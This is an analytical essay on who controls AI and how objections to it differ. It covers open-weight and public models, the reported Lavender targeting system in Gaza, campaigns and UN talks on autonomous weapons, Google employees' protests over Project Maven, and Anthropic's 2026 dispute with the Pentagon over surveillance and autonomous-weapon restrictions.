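Schneier on Security argues that developers choose to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale, and that nothing about the technology forces them to. Chinese companies make smaller, cheaper *open-weight* models and give them away, and people can run some of them on personal computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that others can run it. In Switzerland, universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built a model called Apertus on existing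 public computers, using hydropower and data they had checked was licensed for AI. Its developers don't need to make a profit.

Apertus is good evidence that a capable language model doesn't need a private owner. It is weaker evidence that such a model doesn't need concentrated resources, because it required a supercomputer that few towns, unions or charities could afford. Apertus also isn't a frontier model. The Chinese models come closer to the frontier, and they show that a developer can publish its weights and still compete. But large technology companies build many of these models, with their government's encouragement, so they don't show that power would be widely shared.

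Some of the difficulty comes from the word "frontier", because a developer can stay at the frontier only by keeping up with its rivals. As long as more computing power produces better models, any developer that competes, including a public laboratory, must spend on a similar scale to its rivals. This spending requirement comes partly from the technology and partly from the decision to compete, so a country that only wanted a useful model for its schools and hospitals could ignore it.

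Secrecy has two main justifications. A company may hide its methods so that competitors can't copy them, but a public developer would largely lack that reason. A company may also guard its model's weights because a thief could use the model to attack computer networks or develop weapons. That reason would apply to any responsible owner, and it resembles Winner's argument about plutonium. The more dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, the stronger the case for vetting staff and restricting access, even in a publicly owned laboratory.

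In Winner's terms, training a frontier model currently requires a great deal of computing power under one organisation's control. Training is strongly compatible with private ownership but doesn't require it. Whether such training requires secrecy depends on how dangerous the model is. Someone who objects to billionaires owning AI might therefore welcome a public frontier laboratory, while someone who thinks nobody should control such a powerful system would not.

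### The targeting of people in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used software to help choose targets in Gaza. This software included Gospel, Lavender and, reportedly, a program called Where's Daddy?, which alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his home. Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

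Some of the officers' claims concern the software. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army's checks suggested it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Human Rights Watch separately concluded that the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Other parts of the account concern commanders' decisions. The officers said that early in the war, the army began to treat even junior militants as people it could bomb at home. It allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, and more than 100 for a senior commander. Officers also reviewed Lavender's output quickly. One spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

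The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the military, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and officers must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage.

If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate means that about 10 of every 100 strikes on people Lavender had marked as junior militants would be aimed at the wrong person. The limit on civilian deaths would allow between 1,500 and 2,000 bystanders to die in those 100 strikes. This is a maximum, not a count of actual deaths, but perfect software would not lower it. A critic who mentions only the error rate therefore leaves out what may be the larger part of the harm.

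The software mattered too. The rule about junior militants could affect so many families because the army had such a long list of names, which analysts working by hand would have taken far longer to produce. According to Abraham, the decision to target junior ranks also made commanders want automation. The rule and the software each made the other more deadly, much as the cameras and the lack of accountability made each other more harmful in the example of the two police forces.

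Even the error rate depended partly on the commanders' decisions. The officers said that the number of names depended on how broadly the army defined a militant. When it used a broad definition, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. This is the best evidence in the case for co-production, because Lavender's accuracy can't be judged without knowing which definition the army used.

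The military's defence is close to the neutrality thesis, because it describes the software as an aid and leaves the decisions to people. If that is accurate, it places responsibility for unlawful strikes on the officers who approved them. If the officers spent 20 seconds on a review, the defence describes the official procedure but not what happened. Nothing in the software prevented a longer review, but the main attraction of such a system is speed, and careful checking would use up much of the time it saves. In Winner's terms, the software didn't require a hasty review but was strongly compatible with one.

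*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) takes a much stronger position, describing AI as an active participant in the violence and arguing that it lets a state kill on a large scale while blaming deaths on technical errors. The worry about blame is reasonable, since designers, analysts and commanders can each point to someone else. But Israel rejects the charge of genocide, which Amnesty International and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, among others, have made. In law, genocide requires an intention to destroy a group. Radeljić suggests that genocidal violence might instead emerge from engineered systems, but this could give commanders the very excuse that the paper is meant to deny them.

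The paper is also unreliable about what each system did. It lists Pegasus, which is phone spyware, and Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, among the systems that reportedly automate the choice of targets. Radeljić concedes that military secrecy makes it difficult to trace civilian deaths to particular algorithmic decisions. Secrecy is a problem for the software's defenders too, because outsiders can't check how thoroughly the analysts reviewed its output.

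### What would change an objector's mind

Two people could agree about everything that happened in Gaza and still object to different things. One might accept Lavender if an independent body reviewed every target and the army allowed far fewer civilian deaths. The other might reject any machine that scores people for killing, however strict the rules. Asking them what they would accept would reveal this difference, but working out how much the software and the army each caused would not.

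The distinction between objecting to a technology and objecting to its deployer is therefore most useful as a claim about what would change someone's mind. The distinction can be clear even when the causes cannot be separated. Neither Winner nor Jasanoff gives a reason to doubt that people can have conditions for changing their minds, but their arguments limit how useful those conditions are.

People who object only to how institutions use a technology would accept it under certain conditions, but nobody may be able to meet those conditions. For example, someone might accept plutonium fuel from a government that didn't spy on its citizens to protect it. If Winner is right that the fuel makes such spying almost irresistible, no government will satisfy her for long. In practice, she should then oppose the fuel itself, even though her stated objection is to the spying.

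Living with a technology can also change what people are willing to accept. A resident who would have objected to police street cameras in 2026 might accept them by 2036 because she has forgotten what it was like to cross the city unobserved, even though the police have done nothing to address her objection.

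## What do campaigns against autonomous weapons object to?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a treaty that binds every army, including the ones they trust. They need arguments that apply no matter who deploys the weapons, so most of their objections are to the technology itself. But they also warn about what certain governments would do with the weapons. Some AI researchers have joined them partly to protect AI's reputation.

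### From a 2012 report to the 2026 talks

The opposition began among academics, some of whom founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Politicians paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the issue. In November 2012 it published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, according to Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. It now calls itself Stop Killer Robots and has more than 300 member organisations, according to its *Less autonomy. More humanity*.

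Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with two earlier ones. In 1995 the Convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had begun using them. The members agreed only to weak limits on landmines, so sympathetic governments and campaigners negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide.

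Progress on autonomous weapons was slow. By early 2020, 30 of the Convention's members supported a ban. By 2025, at least 129 countries supported the looser demand for a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations to begin by 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in a message to the Convention's review conference in November 2026, he asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

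Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still committed governments to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions at about two in the morning on the last night of the conference. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a softened agreement that commits nobody to binding rules. It reports that activists blamed the United States as well as Russia.

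As of December 2026, there is no treaty, and governments have until 2028 to work out an agreement that may or may not be binding. Løvold thinks that countries serious about a treaty should now pursue it elsewhere, as they did with landmines. A separate treaty wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, although Rosert and Sauer note that the landmine treaty has influenced even countries that stayed out.

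### Five arguments, sorted by type

| Argument | Type | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons can't tell civilians from combatants | Performance | Weapons that do this reliably enough |
| A machine should not decide to kill a person | In-principle | A human decision to kill |
| Nobody would be responsible for unlawful deaths | In-principle or amplification, depending on the version | For the legal version, laws that make someone answerable |
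| Wars would be easier to start | Amplification | Other effective checks on going to war |
| Abusive governments would use the weapons against protesters | Institutional and amplification | Reform of the government, or keeping the weapons from it |

### Can the weapons tell civilians from combatants?

Under the principle of distinction in the laws of war, armies may attack enemy combatants but must not target civilians. *Losing Humanity* described this as arguably the "bedrock principle" of those laws and said that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (Rosert and Sauer, 2019) found that danger to civilians was still the most prominent part of the campaign's message.

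Distinguishing civilians from combatants takes more than recognising a gun. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that a weapon targeting armed men would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella. In some places, men who take no part in the fighting carry rifles as a matter of honour. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are not lawful targets, but a wounded man lying still can look like one waiting in ambush. Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if it would kill too many civilians for the military advantage it brings, and judging that advantage requires some understanding of the wider war.

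Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, supports a ban but rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. There are few civilian submarines, and tanks and warplanes have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. A weapon that attacked only such targets, in an area without civilians, might be more reliable than a person. He thought a machine would need something close to human-level general intelligence to fight in cities, but that is a weaker reason to rule the weapons out in 2026 than it was in 2016.

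The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons only need to behave better than human soldiers do. Soldiers get frightened and angry, and they often behave badly in war. A robot feels neither fear nor anger, and its designers can make it hold its fire even when that puts it at risk. Sparrow replies that this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. This reply is convincing about the soldier's guilt, but it is a weaker reason for a commander to send soldiers who will kill three civilians when she could send a machine that will kill two.

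Human Rights Watch said in 2025 that it seemed implausible that autonomous weapons could ever make all the necessary judgements. This is still a performance objection, because it is a forecast about technology that could turn out to be wrong. Human Rights Watch also objects that the weapons would violate human dignity even if engineers solved the problem of assessing targets.

### Rosert and Sauer's advice

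Rosert and Sauer also support a ban, and Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They agree that current technology can't reliably identify civilians, but they think the campaign relies too much on that argument. If it were the only objection, autonomous weapons would become acceptable once they could tell civilians from combatants. Opponents of a ban had already noticed this and were drawing campaigners into arguments about what future machines might do.

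The argument about civilians also implies that nothing is wrong with an autonomous weapon that kills only soldiers. Rosert and Sauer reject this because soldiers have human dignity too. They add that the argument may lead to restrictions rather than a ban, such as a rule allowing the weapons on the high seas, where there are few civilians.

The history of landmines suggests this worry is realistic. Campaigners described mines as weapons that can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian. The Convention's members responded in the 1990s by treating "smart" mines differently from "dumb" ones instead of banning both, and a complete ban came only through a separate treaty.

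Rosert and Sauer think the landmine campaign is a poor model for other reasons too. Photographs of people who had lost limbs made the harm from mines obvious. Autonomous weapons don't cause a characteristic injury, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like one with a remote pilot. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, so it isn't clear which weapons a ban on "killer robots" would cover. Rosert and Sauer therefore recommend that campaigners ask for a rule requiring human control over weapons, and that they put dignity first among their reasons for it.

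Basing the case on dignity would make it harder to defeat with better technology, but it would also require opposing the weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Rosert and Sauer accept that the wrong doesn't depend on how well the weapon distinguishes civilians from combatants. They don't say how many additional civilian deaths would lead them to give up the principle.

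### The dignity argument and the cruise missile

According to Rosert and Sauer, a weapon that selects and kills people by itself reduces them to data points, in a process that involves no understanding of what it means to take a life. They argue that it matters to the victims that nobody made a meaningful decision to kill them, even though they would be just as dead if a person had pulled the trigger. They think it matters even more to the society doing the killing, which may lose touch with basic humanitarian standards if none of its soldiers has to live with having killed.

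Sparrow bases a more detailed version on the work of the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat even their enemies in war as persons. Suppose a soldier has someone in his sights, sees that she is a medic and lowers his rifle. He has recognised something about her that gives her a claim on him. If a machine chooses the targets, nobody seems to stand in that relationship to the people it kills.

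Armies already kill people nobody has looked at. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who is there. An artillery crew firing at a point on a map may know no more, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those attacks are compatible with respect for the enemy, it is hard to see why launching an autonomous weapon is not.

Sparrow himself compares autonomous weapons with missiles and mines, and concedes a good deal to the comparison. He says the strongest form of the dignity argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and the officer can have the same relationship with the victims as someone who launches a missile.

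A defender of the argument could reply that the missile officer at least chose the place and had a reason to hit it, whereas an officer who sends a weapon to search a wide area lets the software select who dies there. This answers the comparison with missiles, but not the one with mines. The defender could also accept that the weapons are comparable and condemn the older ones too. Sparrow notes that many people feel uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing. But few people who oppose autonomous weapons also want to abolish artillery.

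Sparrow's own solution is a more modest argument. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow argues that most people similarly feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. He thinks this shared feeling is enough to justify a ban, even if the robot is only a tool.

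This argument depends on evidence about what people feel. Rosert and Sauer cite polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. Those figures alone don't establish revulsion, since some respondents may have objected only because they expected the weapons to malfunction. Later polling published by the campaign found that opponents mainly worried about crossing a moral line.

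Soldiers and voters who have lived with autonomous weapons for 20 years may no longer find them degrading. Rosert and Sauer chose dignity because better technology can't overcome that objection, but the version that best survives the comparison with missiles depends on people's feelings and could fail as they get used to the weapons. Campaigners who rely on that version therefore have good reason to hurry. According to ABC News, Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups want governments to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

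### Who would be responsible?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and its orders were clear. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, but Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to charge, because the more the aircraft makes its own decisions, the less fair it is to blame the programmers or the officer who sent it. He also thinks it makes little sense to blame the aircraft.

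Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks armies owe this accountability to their enemies as a minimum of respect, and to the families of the dead, who are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. If he is right, using autonomous aircraft would be wrong even if they behaved better than human pilots, so his objection is an in-principle one.

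Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, replies that the objection is incoherent, because it treats the weapon as making real decisions without being responsible for them. He summarises his argument in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. If the weapon isn't a moral agent, the people who built and used it are responsible for whatever harm they should have foreseen and could have prevented. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like an unforeseeable gun malfunction. If the weapon is a moral agent, it is responsible for what it does, but it might also have rights, and making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong.

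Robillard thinks the weapons are probably not agents and compares them to institutions. He sees no moral difference between an army that has office staff apply a set of targeting rules and one that puts the same rules into software. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly describes the weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made. On this view, people who object to killer robots should instead object to the organisation that designed and launched them. Robillard worries that talk of a "responsibility gap" gives the people in that organisation an excuse not to examine their own conduct.

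His argument is a good answer to the claim that responsibility vanishes, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the responsible person. A reader commenting on the summary pointed out that so many people contribute to a learning weapon's behaviour that it may be very hard to say which of them is to blame. Human Rights Watch argues that courts would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator couldn't understand, and that there are also obstacles to suing its developers.

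The legal version is an amplification objection, because its claim is that the weapons would make an army less answerable than it is with human soldiers. Governments could at least partly meet this objection without a ban, by making the commander who launches an autonomous weapon legally responsible for whatever it does. Sparrow might object that this is unfair to a commander who couldn't predict the outcome. But a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and launches it anyway has chosen to risk other people's lives, and the law often punishes people for that.

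Requiring a person to approve every attack would not necessarily solve either problem. After one of the 20-second reviews reported in Gaza, a court would at least know whom to question, but the review showed the man on the list little more respect than a fully automatic process would have. Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful" human control. In Human Rights Watch's proposal, this could mean requiring operators to understand how the weapon works and be able to intervene, and limiting where and for how long it operates.

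### Easier wars and stronger governments

A government may be more willing to go to war if it can fight without losing its own soldiers. This argument resembles the one about cheap surveillance, except that the government is held back by the risk to soldiers' lives rather than by police budgets. It assumes that without this restraint the government would start wars it shouldn't. When a country is defending itself against an invasion, losing fewer soldiers is simply a benefit.

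Sparrow accepts that robotic weapons are likely to make war more common, but he says this isn't specific to autonomy. A drone with a pilot sitting safely in another country has the same effect. He is right about the risk to soldiers, so a campaigner who relies on this argument should oppose remotely piloted drones as well.

Autonomy does add something else, though, as Sparrow's account of why the military wants it suggests. A long-range drone with a remote pilot sends huge amounts of data by satellite, which limits how many an army can fly at once. The army also has to train and pay the operators. Autonomous weapons would largely remove these limits. If a hundred people could launch and supervise ten thousand weapons, even a small government, or a small group within one, could use force on a scale that now takes a large and willing army. This amplification objection applies to autonomy in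 particular, and it becomes stronger as the weapons improve.

Human Rights Watch also expects police forces to use autonomous weapons, and has two objections to their use against protesters. One is about performance. A machine could easily mistake a peaceful march for a riot, because protesters may wear masks or helmets and a crowd can push and shove without being violent. The other is about who has the weapons, since an abusive government could use them to suppress dissent. Human Rights Watch quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, who argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they rarely used it.

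Human Rights Watch would also object if the same government sent human police to shoot at the same crowd, so the objection is partly institutional. But a ruler who wants to fire on a crowd currently needs people who will do it, and some of them may refuse. Christof Heyns, a UN expert who warned about these weapons in 2013, wrote of a "natural inhibition" against killing other human beings. Police and soldiers have often overcome it, but no ruler can be sure that they will. Autonomous weapons would remove that uncertainty, so the objection is also an amplification objection.

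The argument about mistakes can work against the argument about tyrants. A weapon that could reliably identify individuals in a crowd would be less likely to shoot a peaceful protester by accident, but an abusive government could use the same ability to find the protest's organisers. Campaigners who tell such a government that its weapons are too inaccurate give it a reason to buy more accurate ones.

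The UN talks are also badly suited to this problem because they have concentrated on armed conflict. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers peacetime policing as well, but the governments most likely to use the weapons against their own citizens may be especially reluctant to sign it.

### The move towards "digital dehumanisation"

In the 2020s campaigners began to describe the problem more broadly. Amnesty International (2021) said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions would "intensify the digital dehumanisation of society". Digital dehumanisation was a central theme when members of the campaign from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023). They defined it as a process that reduces people to data points, which are then used for decisions or actions that harm them.

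On this account, autonomous weapons are the worst case of something already common. Writing as the campaign's outreach manager in *Digital Dehumanisation*, Jones mentions them alongside facial recognition and predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Another of the campaign's pages puts the weapons at the "most extreme end of the spectrum" of increasing automation. SGI (2023), a Buddhist organisation that took part in the campaign, explained that the new approach presented killer robots as a present reality instead of a futuristic problem.

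This is close to what Rosert and Sauer had recommended, and it addresses their complaint that the phrase "killer robots" sounds like science fiction. They may not have caused the change, since campaigners had appealed to dignity from early on. The new message also didn't replace the old one. Human Rights Watch's 2025 report still discusses mistakes about civilians, and it does so before discussing dignity.

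The broader message also covers systems that aren't autonomous weapons, such as Lavender, whose scoring of people fits the definition of digital dehumanisation. A program that refuses someone a loan fits it too. The campaign can rightly say that killing is far worse than refusing a loan, but its argument then depends more on the severity of the harm than on the use of data.

Human Rights Watch applies the idea more narrowly in its treaty proposals. It wants to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people by matching them to a profile, such as a certain weight or heat pattern. Other autonomous weapons could remain legal under rules that keep people in control. A system that shoots down incoming rockets might therefore be acceptable, though a blanket objection to autonomy would rule it out.

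### Researchers who wanted to protect AI

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They described the weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. They were also concerned for AI itself, fearing that weapons developers would tarnish their field and that a public backlash against AI would deprive society of its benefits.

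This objection to one use of AI comes from people who want AI to succeed. It depends on public opinion, not on whether the weapons make mistakes or which army has them. If voters came to accept autonomous weapons, fear of a backlash would no longer be a reason to ban them, though the researchers' other reasons would remain. Their interest in AI's reputation doesn't make them wrong about the weapons. The letter pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and few people think less of those bans because they also served the chemists' interests.

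However, warning about killer robots to protect AI's reputation can backfire. With advice from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the Future of Life Institute later produced *Slaughterbots*, a widely seen film about swarms of small drones that hunt people down. The film might make viewers want a treaty, but it might also make them more afraid of AI.

The campaign's newer message creates a similar problem for these researchers. According to Stop Killer Robots, the idea of digital dehumanisation can bring in people who campaign for workers' rights or against state surveillance. A researcher who signed the letter to protect AI's reputation could support the same weapons treaty as these campaigners, but might be reluctant to join a campaign that puts autonomous weapons on a spectrum with much of what the AI industry sells.

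## What do employees and companies refuse when they refuse military work?

Even without a treaty, AI engineers can refuse to build software for an army, and their employers can refuse to sell it or can attach conditions to the sale. These refusals look alike but can have different aims. The Google employees who protested in 2018 wanted their company to stay out of war altogether. When Anthropic disagreed with the Pentagon in 2026, it was already working for the military and wanted to continue, except for two uses.

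### Google and Project Maven

In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google was building software to detect and track vehicles and other objects and send the results to the Pentagon. The letter, reprinted in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, begins with the employees' belief that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

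The Google employees who objected to Project Maven were worried about what the military could do with the software, not about mistakes it might make. Flawless software would not have satisfied them, and might have worried them more. They mentioned public fear of biased AI, but only as a threat to Google's reputation. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They answered that once the military had it, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks.

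The Google employees who signed the letter objected mainly to the Pentagon's business, which is war, and to Google's part in it. They might have accepted a different client. Nothing in the letter applies to a rescue service that uses the same software to find cars stranded in a flood.

The signatories' objection to Google's part is unusual because it would no longer apply if another company did the work. Defenders of the contract had pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon were also involved. That is a fair reply to someone who hopes to prevent drone strikes, since Google's withdrawal might prevent none, but not to someone who doesn't want to help carry them out. The signatories wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies, and that its history and its motto, "don't be evil", set it apart. They also warned that the contract would make it harder to recruit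 staff, a reason even a manager with no objection to war might accept.

Some of these protests had little to do with AI. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, Microsoft employees urged their company to withdraw its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, because many of them didn't want their work "used for waging war". An army can use cloud computing to store payroll records as well as to run AI. Google did not bid for the contract, partly because it lacked the security clearances and also because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles.

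### Google's weapons pledge

Google published those principles in June 2018 and let its Maven contract lapse. *An open letter to tell Google* (2018) points out that the company pledged not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military. The employees had objected to a client and a line of business, and Google responded by limiting certain uses. It could keep the Pentagon as a customer as long as it avoided weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

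Google removed the clauses on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, according to TechRadar. In April 2026 more than 600 employees signed a new letter, after reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Google's Gemini model on classified networks. Quartz reports that they asked Google to reject all classified work, because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

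This argument is more specific than the one in 2018. A company can forbid a use in its contract, but on a classified network it has to trust the client to respect the contract. Someone who trusted the Pentagon could accept that arrangement, so the objection is largely institutional. The objection didn't prevail. *How Google made peace with war* reports that the Pentagon reached agreements for classified AI services with seven companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

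### What AI professionals said in 2020

Open letters show that some employees object, but not how many of their colleagues agree. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 160 American AI professionals about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Nearly 40% were neutral and 38% were positive, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020).

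The survey also described particular projects, including a contract to make soldiers more effective in battle with augmented reality headsets, which overlay information on what the wearer sees. CSET reports that respondents were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses. The Pentagon was the client for both kinds of project, so the difference came from the task. Someone who objected to the Pentagon as an institution would have had reason to refuse its humanitarian projects too. CSET later compared the results with those of another survey and again found that most technology professionals were willing to work with the Pentagon and that their opinions varied by end use.

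*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) takes its title from two respondents. One gave "cool projects" as the best reason to accept Pentagon work, and the other gave the longer phrase as the best reason to refuse it. The second answer combines an institutional objection to the "murderous" war machine with an amplification objection to making it more efficient.

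These results are now mostly of historical interest. The sample was small, the battlefield projects didn't include autonomous weapons, and the survey came years before the Pentagon began buying general-purpose models. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, gathered later evidence from business decision-makers at AI firms, who found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Bowne considers those rules among the biggest obstacles. The engineers who would do the work may not share the decision-makers' views.

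### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history. Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because once it had delivered a model, it could neither see how the Pentagon used it nor shut it down.

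In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

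Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He listed military work that Claude already did, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

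About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael, that called Anthropic a "hostile party". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". They didn't reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

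The dispute also divided Anthropic's competitors from some of their staff. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. TechRadar reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the Pentagon had said the company would not get to make operational decisions.

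### Which refusal would a better model remove?

Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each refusal. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". His example was the detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that the government can legally buy without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Justice Sotomayor made the same argument about cheap GPS tracking. It is an amplification objection, because a better model would combine the records more thoroughly, which would strengthen the objection.

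Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so he doesn't object to machine surveillance in principle, though the phrase about democratic values might suggest that he does. One defence of treating foreign and domestic surveillance differently is that a government has more power over its own citizens, and they need to be able to organise against it. That might not reassure a French or Kenyan person whose records the same model had pieced together.

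Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because, he wrote, today's frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for them. He added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. A sufficiently reliable model would remove this objection, but campaigners who think no machine should decide to kill would still object.

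He then wrote that without oversight, nobody could rely on the weapons to show the judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". By oversight he may have meant rules about where the weapons can operate and who answers for what they do. He can't have meant a person approving each attack, because by his definition a fully autonomous weapon has no person in the loop. The Pentagon would have to supply such rules, so a better model would not be enough.

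| Reason for refusing | Type | Effect of a better model | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance would show the government too much of its citizens' lives | Amplification | Makes it stronger | Laws that restrict the practice |
| AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons | Performance | Removes it | Convincing tests |
| Autonomous weapons lack proper oversight | Partly performance, partly institutional | Removes only part of it | Rules and checks on the military |

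Amodei had gone further in a January 2026 essay, which according to Lin discussed the need for "bright red lines" on both surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". That is an amplification objection to the weapons, and making them more reliable would not answer it. It is unclear from the February statement whether Anthropic would still refuse on those grounds once the weapons worked.

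Supporters could easily have missed the difference between the two refusals. One online commenter took the statement to mean that Anthropic would willingly power fully autonomous weapons once they were reliable, and worried that some of its employees and some signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" hadn't noticed this and would disagree. This reading leaves out the point about oversight, but the worry is reasonable, because someone who signed in the belief that a machine should never decide to kill was supporting a company that had not ruled that out.

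### Are the two prohibitions clear?

The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought both of the company's prohibitions were vague. In *The Situation*, Wittes (2026) noted that governments have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons and described Amodei's objection to them as "not a point of principle". The American military wasn't using fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was willing to do research on them, so Wittes suspected that this half of the dispute was largely or entirely hypothetical. He also asked about defensive systems that target drones rather than people, since falling debris can still kill someone.

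Wittes considered the prohibition on "mass surveillance" a bigger problem, because the Pentagon presumably had current uses for Claude that it would block. American surveillance law doesn't use the term. Using cameras to match the face of everyone approaching the Pentagon against pictures of known terrorists is legal mass surveillance, while intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants would be illegal. If Anthropic meant to prohibit only illegal surveillance, the prohibition would add nothing to "all lawful uses", so it must have wanted to block some legal surveillance, but it didn't explain which.

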